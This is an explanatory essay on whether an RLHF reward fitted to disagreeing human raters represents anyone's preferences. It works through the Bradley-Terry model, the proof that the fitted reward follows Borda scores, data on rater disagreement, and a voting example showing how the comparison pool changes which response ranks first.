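# Whether a reward fitted to disagreeing raters counts as preference alignment

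## The fitted reward and the case against calling it aligned

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer asks people to compare a language model's responses, fits a scoring function to their choices, and then trains the model to produce responses that score well. Developers and researchers commonly describe the result as "aligned with human preferences". But the people who make the comparisons often disagree, and the scoring function still gives each response a single number. The question of whose preferences that number represents, if anyone's, is partly philosophical and partly mathematical, and the mathematics comes from voting theory.

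### From comparisons to a score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this training alone tends to produce a model that repeats the patterns of the corpus, including harmful ones. The qualities developers want instead are hard to write as a formula, and people recognize them more easily than they define them. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct answer to which is better, but a reader can still choose between them.

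OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for training models on such choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers to a range of prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends). OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then acted as raters (also called annotators or labelers), ranking between four and nine responses to a given prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and the dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. Other developers ask raters to choose between two responses or to grade how much better one is. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone reduces the raters' answers to a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, which discards the strength of the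 preference.

Developers usually convert these records into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a real number, and that the chance of a rater choosing $y$ over $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

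Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher response a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

The reward model is a neural network, typically a language model with its last layer replaced, that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out the number $r$. Training adjusts the network so as to minimize the loss

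$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. A record adds little to the loss if the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one (0.13 for a lead of 2) and a good deal if the scores lie the wrong way round (2.13 for a deficit of 2). The outcome is the fitted reward: a single score per response, learned from the pooled comparisons of all raters.

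Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 70 choose the first. Taken by itself, this pair pulls the reward gap towards about 0.85, the value at which $\sigma$ equals 0.7. Because the formula has no variable for the rater, the gap would be the same whether all 100 raters waver and each pick the first response seven times in ten, or 70 firmly prefer the first and 30 firmly prefer the second.

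In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, and the criterion the rater applied can be another. They point to a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data has no input that shows which criterion the rater used.

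In the last stage the developer trains the language model on the score. The model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards higher scores, subject to a penalty for moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point, KL measures how far apart their response distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn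 in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an error in combining raters' judgements can look minor in the reward but have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The method still fits an implicit Bradley-Terry reward to the same pooled comparisons, so the same question arises about what that reward represents.

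Developers still use the version with a separate reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, includes a reinforcement learning stage for which the developers collected no new labels and instead used scores from an existing open reward model. A fitted reward can therefore shape models whose developers never worked with raters.

### What the label claims

The language of preference alignment is standard in research papers. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) states, "Training on human feedback aligns language models with human preferences", and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RLHF as "the dominant paradigm for aligning language models to human preferences". Developers also use this language for their products. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* states that the company used supervised training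 and RLHF "to align with human preferences for helpfulness and safety".

The label "aligned" concerns only the responses people want from an assistant. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* distinguishes these from the responses people would themselves give, and a model can fit one set and miss the other. For example, a person may want a balanced summary from an assistant and still argue one side at dinner.

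It is less clear whose preferences these are, since the term "human preferences" doesn't specify. Siththaranjan and colleagues refer more narrowly to the preferences of annotators, and Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT was not aligned to any broader notion of "human values". The case against the label is that even if the raters are the right people to ask, the fitted reward doesn't represent their preferences.

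### Four responses and two camps

A user asks a language model for its frank opinion on a contested public question, such as whether voting should be compulsory. There are four candidate responses. Response A argues for one side and response C for the other. Response B summarizes both sides without choosing, and response D declines to answer. The raters fall into two camps:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third | Last |
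|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | D | C |
| 40% | C | B | D | A |

Each rater has a complete and consistent ranking and follows it when shown a pair. All of them prefer the summary to the refusal, and the refusal to an argument for the side they oppose. They disagree about which argument is best and which is worst. The training data will contain some records where A was chosen over C and others where C was chosen over A, and no record identifies the camp it came from. The reward model has to score all four responses on a single scale.

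### The argument

The closest published statement of the case against calling the fitted reward aligned is Gârbacea (2026), *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She argues that a single reward serves a hypothetical "average user" who matches no real person particularly well. In one of her examples, 60% of raters prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats, and training favours directness. That example shows a minority losing out rather than a reward that matches nobody, because with only two options the reward agrees with the majority. A ranking has to cover at least three responses before it can match nobody. Gârbacea concludes that models should learn each user's preferences separately, but the argument against the label doesn't depend on any particular remedy.

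1. A model is aligned with human preferences only if its training target represents preferences that people hold.
2. Raters' labels express their preferences.
3. Raters differ in those preferences, and do not merely err.
4. The fitted reward combines the differing preferences by a Borda-like rule, whose result may match no rater.
5. Such a result represents people only if the rule has some further claim to speak for them, and this rule has none.

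Therefore training on a fitted reward does not earn a model the label "aligned with human preferences".

Fitting a reward to disagreeing raters does not by itself justify calling the reward aligned with their preferences. This argument does not apply to the many prompts on which raters largely agree. On other prompts, the fitted reward may happen to match some rater's ranking, but calling it aligned with that rater's preferences would then be true only by coincidence.

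An obvious reply to premise 1 is that people like the results. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's in about 85% of comparisons, and raters who supplied none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that RLHF improved the model, but it does little to settle what the reward represents, because models trained toward many different targets could beat a weak alternative. In the voting example, a model that moved from D to B would please every rater, but they would still disagree about whether it should have moved to A or C instead.

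Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on behavioural science to challenge premise 2. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they point out that RLHF presupposes that raters have preferences about the responses and that the task captures them. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. In their own work with two human feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those figures concern ratings of harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be a more direct task than answering a survey question, particularly where one response is plainly better. Their challenge doesn't support calling the fitted reward aligned, because if many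 of the raters' labels express no preference, a reward fitted to them has an even weaker claim to represent preferences.

Premise 3 conflicts with the usual interpretation of the data. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth, as though raters were interchangeable. The InstructGPT raters agreed about 73% of the time, but that rate alone does not show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from differences of opinion. Most of the comparisons had only one rater, so the data could not show whether raters disagreed about them.

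Premise 4 rests on a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, under idealized conditions, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to another response drawn from the comparison pool. The premise requires only that this ranking can differ from every rater's own ranking.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. A rule for combining preferences might legitimately represent people because they accepted it, because it treats them fairly, or because it serves them well. Acceptance looks like the least promising reason. Developers adopted the Bradley-Terry model as a statistical tool, and Halpern and colleagues complain that this framing makes a choice among aggregation rules look like a technical detail. Coyne thinks that raters could have real authority over a model's behaviour, but only if they were a random or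 representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by them. OpenAI instead picked the InstructGPT raters by a screening test.

The rule may also fail to serve people well. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to offer less of it. Most users gain slightly, but those who needed the grant lose a great deal. This case is hypothetical, but there is some evidence that actual reward models represent groups unevenly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined the opinions that reward models score highly on controversial topics and found them poorly aligned with several demographic groups. Neither the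 example nor the study rules out every defence of the rule. Unequal results may come from a poor choice of raters, and a rule can be defensible even if it sometimes serves a minority badly.

### Four ways to deny a premise

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's judgements to new cases, supply evidence about a matter of fact or a community's preferences, or hold authority as representatives of a population. Each role suggests a different account of what the fitted reward rewards. Four such accounts bear on the argument, and each involves rejecting one of its premises.

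- On the group reading, the reward represents a collective preference that no single member need hold, and the rule has a claim to speak for the group (against premise 5).
- On the average reading, the reward represents how well a response satisfies raters on average, which gives the rule a claim of a different kind (also against premise 5).
- On the guideline reading, raters apply the developer's instructions, so their labels do not express their own preferences (against premise 2).
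- On the ideal-rater reading, raters are fallible judges of what an idealized reasonable rater would choose, and their disagreements are errors (against premise 3).

Denying a premise blocks the argument but doesn't necessarily show that the label is accurate. Someone who adopts the guideline reading, for instance, no longer has to explain how one reward can represent raters who disagree. But on that reading the model is trained to follow a company's instructions, and "aligned with human preferences" is an odd description of such a model.

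## Disagreement as error and disagreement as conflict

According to Premise 3, raters differ in their preferences and do not merely err. When two raters see the same pair of responses and choose differently, one of them may have made a mistake, such as missing a false statement in the response they chose. They may also have different tastes or values. One may want a short answer and the other a thorough one, or one may think the model should have refused. Or they may have understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

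The cause of the disagreement determines what more data would achieve. If raters share a preference and sometimes make mistakes, asking more raters gives a better estimate of that preference. If they have opposed tastes or values, asking more raters only measures the size of each group more precisely. If they understood the question differently, a clearer question might remove the disagreement.

### Why pooled labels cannot separate the causes

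Like the earlier 70/30 split, the 60/40 split between A and C in the voting example could come from two firm camps or from raters who each pick A six times in ten. Comparing one rater with another can't distinguish these cases, because two raters drawn at random make the same choice 52% of the time in both ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). We can tell them apart only by showing raters the same pair again. Raters who waver repeat their choice 52% of the time, while raters with firm views repeat it every time.

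Adding more pairs also doesn't show whether raters waver or disagree with each other. A population of identical raters, each choosing a response with probability equal to the share of real raters who chose it, would leave the same pooled record. Their choices might not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, but a poor fit wouldn't distinguish wavering from disagreement. The formal model that Siththaranjan and colleagues use has the same ambiguity. They compute the chance of a choice by averaging over the hidden context, and the average can be the same whether that context is the rater's identity or a momentary lapse.

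Developers could learn more about why raters disagree by recording who made each choice and repeating some comparisons, but the usual datasets contain little of either kind of information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Over 99.9% of the combinations of a prompt and a pair of models had only one judgement. Even when many raters judge the same pair, the cause of their disagreement remains unclear if each rater judges it only once. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two pairs of summaries from an earlier OpenAI dataset. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair and chose unanimously on the other. The even split could mean that the raters formed two camps, or that the summaries were about equally good and no rater had a strong preference.

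### When the deviations average out

Disagreement does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a result that favours the standard method. Let $u(y,z)$ be the utility of response $y$ in hidden context $z$, which might stand for a particular rater, and let $\bar{u}(y)$ be the average of that utility over all contexts. The deviation is

$$\varepsilon(y) = u(y,z) - \bar{u}(y)$$

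Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that these deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses. Independence means that a rater who likes one response more than average is no more or less likely to do so for another. Identical distribution means that no response divides the raters more than any other. The theorem also assumes a technical condition ensuring that a response with even slightly higher average utility than another wins more than half of their comparisons. Under these assumptions, the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility.

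A rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ when the lead of $y$ in average utility is larger than $\varepsilon(y') - \varepsilon(y)$. Under the theorem's assumptions, this difference has the same distribution for every pair, so the share of raters who choose $y$ depends only on the size of its lead and never falls as the lead grows. If the deviations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a response with a lead of 1 wins about 76% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 2 wins about 92%. If one response has higher average utility than another, it therefore does at least as well against every rival and wins most of the comparisons between the two. Its Borda score is then higher, and so is its fitted reward.

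The deviations in the theorem can be real differences of taste rather than mistakes, provided that the tastes vary independently from one response to the next. The theorem therefore identifies conditions under which raters can disagree sincerely and the fitted reward still ranks responses by the raters' average satisfaction, but it doesn't refute premise 3.

The voting example breaks both conditions. Raters who place an above-average value on A place a below-average value on C, so the deviations are linked. A and C also divide the raters far more than the summary or the refusal does. Any trait that shapes a rater's view of many responses, such as political outlook, subject expertise or a liking for brevity, can link the deviations in this way.

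Slips can also break the conditions, because raters make more of them on some responses than on others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons from raters it did not expect to check facts thoroughly. The raters often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Such errors bias the fitted reward in one direction, and adding similar raters would not correct them. When the conditions fail, the fitted reward can rank responses in a different order from their average utility.

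### Published agreement rates

Early RLHF papers reported how often two people chose the same response, where guessing would produce agreement half the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time, and that a separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Bai and colleagues found that these raters agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63% of about 320 comparisons.

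These rates are several years old. Raters would agree 73% of the time if one response in every pair were better and each rater independently picked it 84% of the time. They would also agree 73% of the time if they never made mistakes, agreed completely on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. The small drop is good evidence that the models had not only learned the habits of particular people. But the drop would also be small if raters disagreed sharply within each group, as long as every group contained a similar mix of opinions.

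Changing the question gives a better clue to why raters disagree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time, while raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from how raters combined the two criteria, either because they understood the question differently or because they gave the criteria different weight. Even with separate questions, raters disagreed about a third of the time.

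### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why raters disagree. Earlier public datasets either had one rater per pair of responses or merged several raters' labels into one, so the researchers obtained the individual labels behind two of them. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs and stated whether their preferred response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

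Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where every rater saw a tie or had only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of contested pairs and recorded the apparent causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

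| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
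| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Raters disagree most often for mundane reasons. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer. A rater who prefers the short one hasn't made a mistake. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server and the other began acting as one. Both are fair readings of the request.

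Only the last row of the table looks like slips, since raters may have missed an error or misjudged how serious it was. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the text of the responses and didn't ask the raters. If one response is much longer than the other, they could attribute the disagreement to length even when one of the raters wasn't paying attention. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

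### How reward models score contested pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on every rater's label should give contested responses similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset. On new pairs, they measured each model's predicted probability that the higher-reward response would win. A value near 0.5 would mean the two responses had similar rewards.

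When the researchers trained reward models on the majority's choice in MultiPref, this probability averaged 0.80 on contested pairs and 0.79 on pairs where no rater opposed the majority. Training on all the individual labels lowered these averages to 0.66 and 0.67 but left them nearly equal. On HelpSteer2, the reward models were slightly less confident about contested pairs than about the others, at 0.72 compared with 0.75 when trained on majority labels and 0.68 compared with 0.72 when trained on all labels. The reward gap between two responses therefore gives little indication of whether people disagree about them.

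A reward model predicts choices on new pairs from features of the text, and conflicting labels may lead it to rely on the wrong features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to produce reward models that relied on superficial cues such as formatting. Reward models also match raters' judgements less closely when the raters disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, and on some pairs the raters split almost evenly across all the options. The scores of leading reward models correlated less with the raters' judgements on the contested pairs than on the full set.

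### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that is meant to make such disagreement visible. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and the chance of a rater choosing $y$ over $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

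where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method uses the same pooled labels as before. It can learn that a response is divisive because such a response wins some comparisons against strong rivals and loses some against weak ones, which a large $s(y)$ explains better than any single score.

A summary figure then estimates how much of the variation in utility the responses themselves account for:

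$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

Hidden context accounts for the remainder, $1 - r^2$. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured $r^2$ on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. A second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of utility values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively.

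The combined figure fell because the researchers had mixed labels made under two different instructions. The test therefore confirms that the method can detect a hidden context known to be there, but it doesn't measure how much the raters differed from one another. The same problem could arise unnoticed if raters understood a single instruction in different ways. Mixing labels like this can also affect safety. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of a set of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 4% for a reward model trained on the harmlessness data alone.

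The value of 0.89 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. If the responses vary widely in quality, the variance of $\mu(y)$ is large and $r^2$ will be high, even if raters disagree a lot about responses of similar quality. A large $s(y)$ is also ambiguous, because the same formula describes raters who share a preference but make random errors in applying it.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on disagreement between actual raters. They measured how well each reward model could tell contested pairs from others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The mean-and-variance method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, though it was less accurate at predicting which response raters preferred. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also uses ties and the strength of each preference, scored 0.62 on MultiPref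 and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicts the spread of raters' scores from 1 to 5 had the highest score, 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models detect some disagreement, but a developer who used them to find contested pairs would still miss many.

### How much of the disagreement is more than noise

Repeated judgements are the most direct way to measure noise. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored responses from 1 to 100. When the same person scored nearly identical material twice, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 cases. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful a prompt was. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points.

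Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater had given identical material conflicting scores. They attributed the inconsistencies on generic content to raters having no real preference, and most of those on value-laden content to raters forming a preference on the spot. Disagreement about a moral or political question can therefore also contain a good deal of noise, although a rater whose scores drift may still choose consistently between two responses.

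*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) shows that one person's judgement is a weak guide, even on everyday topics. About nine new raters scored the text of each response in 100 innocuous conversations from PRISM. The reliability of a single rater's score was 0.24, meaning that differences between the responses explained about a quarter of the variation in scores. The rest came from noise and from the raters, including any tendency to score everything high or low. Averaging the nine raters raised reliability to 0.74. But a reliable average doesn't imply a shared preference. If 60% of a population loves a response and 40% hates it, large samples will give nearly the same lukewarm average each time, even though nobody holds that view.

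The strength of a preference helps to separate error from conflict. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Choices of "slightly better" had low consistency. Choices of "much better" were more consistent, and the researchers used only these to test their models. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that strong, opposed choices are a better sign of conflict than disagreement alone.

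Zhang and colleagues counted such cases in their test data and found that raters significantly preferred opposite responses on 74 of 500 pairs from MultiPref (about 15%) and 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2 (about 12%). A looser estimate counts all contested pairs except those where the researchers saw an error in a response, which gives about 34% of the pairs in MultiPref and 18% of those in HelpSteer2. Both estimates are rough, because a strong preference can result from a rater's mistake and the researchers may have misread some causes of disagreement. On this evidence, between an eighth and a third of pairs involve disagreement that is more than noise.

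The share depends heavily on the prompts. Raters can disagree over length and format on almost any request. Taste matters more in creative writing, and interpretation matters more when the request is vague. Conflicts of value arise mostly over prompts that touch on safety, morality or politics. This explains why disputes over safety refusals appear in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to elicit harmful answers, but not in the HelpSteer2 sample. When one response is plainly better, as when only one of two answers to a factual question is correct, raters mostly agree, and their disagreements are more likely to be mistakes. Premise 3 is false for those prompts, but it holds for a substantial minority of the comparisons developers use to fit rewards.

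## The Borda count and what the fitted reward ranks first

According to premise 4, the fitted reward combines conflicting preferences by a Borda-like rule, and the resulting ranking may differ from every rater's. The Borda count is a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins.

### The Borda score

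For a reward model, the candidates are the responses to a prompt. The rivals come from the comparison pool, the set of responses from which the developer draws the pairs that raters see. Let $w(z)$ be the frequency of response $z$ in the pool, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. The Borda score of $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \sum_z w(z)\, P(y \succ z)$$

A response compared with itself counts as a tie, so $P(y \succ y) = 1/2$. The scores below leave out this self-comparison. If all responses are equally common in the pool, leaving it out changes the scores but not their order.

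Siththaranjan and colleagues give a second way to calculate the score. They find the share of the pool that each rater places below the response, then average these shares over all raters. The score therefore depends only on the response's position in each rater's ranking, so a slight preference for one response over another counts as much as a strong one.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

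The theorem concerns a single prompt. It assumes that the developer draws pairs independently from a fixed pool, collects unlimited comparisons, and lets the reward model give each response any reward. The reward that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss is then higher for $y$ than for $y'$ exactly when $y$ has the higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. With unlimited data, the loss becomes

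$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, a tiny change to any one reward leaves the loss level, so the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. That derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = w(y)\sum_z w(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

The bracket contains the share of raters that the model predicts will prefer $y$ to $z$, minus the share who actually do. Setting the derivative to zero gives

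$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \sum_z w(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The fitted reward must therefore predict each response's average win rate correctly, even if it is wrong about every individual pair.

Let $f(t) = \sum_z w(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$, the average win rate that the model predicts for a response with reward $t$. The function is the same for every response, and it increases with $t because each of its terms does. Since $\mathrm{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

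Developers sometimes add a penalty on large rewards to keep them finite. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that when all responses are equally common, the penalty adds to this equation a term that also rises with the reward, so the order of the responses stays the same.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for average win rates to Ernst Zermelo. They note that Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it while assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

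Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem on artificial data. The alternatives were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1, and the hidden context was a coin flip $z$, either 0 or 1. An alternative below 0.8 had utility $a$, and one at or above 0.8 had utility $2az$. The average utility was $a$ in both ranges, because an alternative in the upper range had utility $2a$ half the time and 0 the other half.

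A reward that tracked average utility would therefore keep rising up to $a = 1$. The Borda score rises to 0.9 just below the threshold and then drops to 0.45, because an alternative in the upper range loses to almost everything in the lower range whenever the coin shows 0. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda scores, so they were not highest for the alternatives with the highest average utility. The test had only one dimension and a known pool, but it shows that ordinary training can come close to the theoretical optimum in such a case.

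### The four responses and two camps

In the voting example, 60% of raters rank the responses in the order A, B, D, C, and 40% rank them in the order C, B, D, A. A and C argue for opposite sides, B summarizes both sides, and D is a refusal. Suppose the four are equally common in the pool. Each row of the table gives the share of raters who prefer that response to each of the others.

| Response | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Borda score | Fitted reward |
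|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.600 | 0.32 |
| B | 40% | – | 60% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.54 |
| C | 40% | 40% | – | 40% | 0.400 | −0.32 |
| D | 40% | 0% | 60% | – | 0.333 | −0.54 |

The summary has the highest Borda score, although no rater ranks it first. It scores two thirds because every rater places it above two of the three other responses. A scores 0.6 because 60% of raters place it above all three others and the rest place it last.

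The fitted order is B, A, C, D, which matches neither camp's ranking. It also differs from the majority's preference on two pairs. B has a higher reward than A, even though A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. C has a higher reward than D, the refusal, even though 60% of raters prefer the refusal.

The fitted model also gives wrong estimates of how many raters prefer one response to another. B's reward is about 0.22 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 55.4% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It predicts that 70.1% prefer B to C and 74.5% prefer B to D, while the true shares are 60% and 100%. The predicted and true shares both average 66.7%, as the proof requires, so the overestimates against A and C add up to the underestimate against D.

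A response can benefit in this way without being a compromise. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with 7 Borda points to blue's 6 and green's 2, even though three of the five people put blue first. The resulting order of red, blue, green is again one that nobody holds, so three responses are enough for the fitted reward to match no rater's ranking.

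### The comparison pool can change the winner

Suppose the developer removes refusals from the pool before raters see any pairs. The raters' preferences among A, B and C stay the same, but the Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. The fitted rewards are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, so A comes first and the full order matches the majority camp's ranking of A, B, C.

Whether the pool includes a refusal that nobody ranks first therefore determines whether the model takes a side. Later training can magnify the difference. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the rewards from the full pool multiply the odds of the summary against A by about 9, while those from the pool without refusals multiply the odds of A against the summary by about 15.

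The frequency of refusals matters as well as their presence. Subtracting A's Borda score from B's, with self-comparisons counted as ties, gives

$$\mathrm{Borda}(B) - \mathrm{Borda}(A) = 0.4\,w(D) - 0.1\,\big(w(A)+w(B)\big)$$

B gains on A through comparisons with the refusal, because all raters prefer B to the refusal but only 60% prefer A to it. A gains on B through their direct comparisons, which A wins. A and B do equally well against C, so C's frequency does not enter the comparison between them. If A, B and C are equally common, the summary (B) ranks first only when refusals make up more than one seventh of the pool.

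Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and note the classic complaint that it favours the bland over the distinctive. In the voting example, the compromise ranks first only if the pool contains enough responses that it beats easily. The response that the fitted reward ranks first therefore depends on the pool as well as on the raters' preferences. Whether such a compromise can be the group's preference is a separate question.

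Developers often generate the pool by sampling from a language model, so the frequencies partly reflect what that model tends to produce. A model that often refuses would produce a pool in which the summary wins. If training then made refusals rare, a second round of comparisons with the same raters could favour A. Developers can also change the winner without intending to, for example by filtering out refusals to save raters' time. Similarly, An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference-learning objectives can implement a voting rule such as the Borda count even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

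### Near-duplicate responses

The pool can also change when the same answer appears in several wordings. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a near-copy of a candidate cannot change whether that candidate or one of its near-copies wins, or which other candidate wins if none of them does. The Borda count lacks this property, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem arises naturally with language models, whose outputs tend to repeat a few answers with mainly the phrasing changed.

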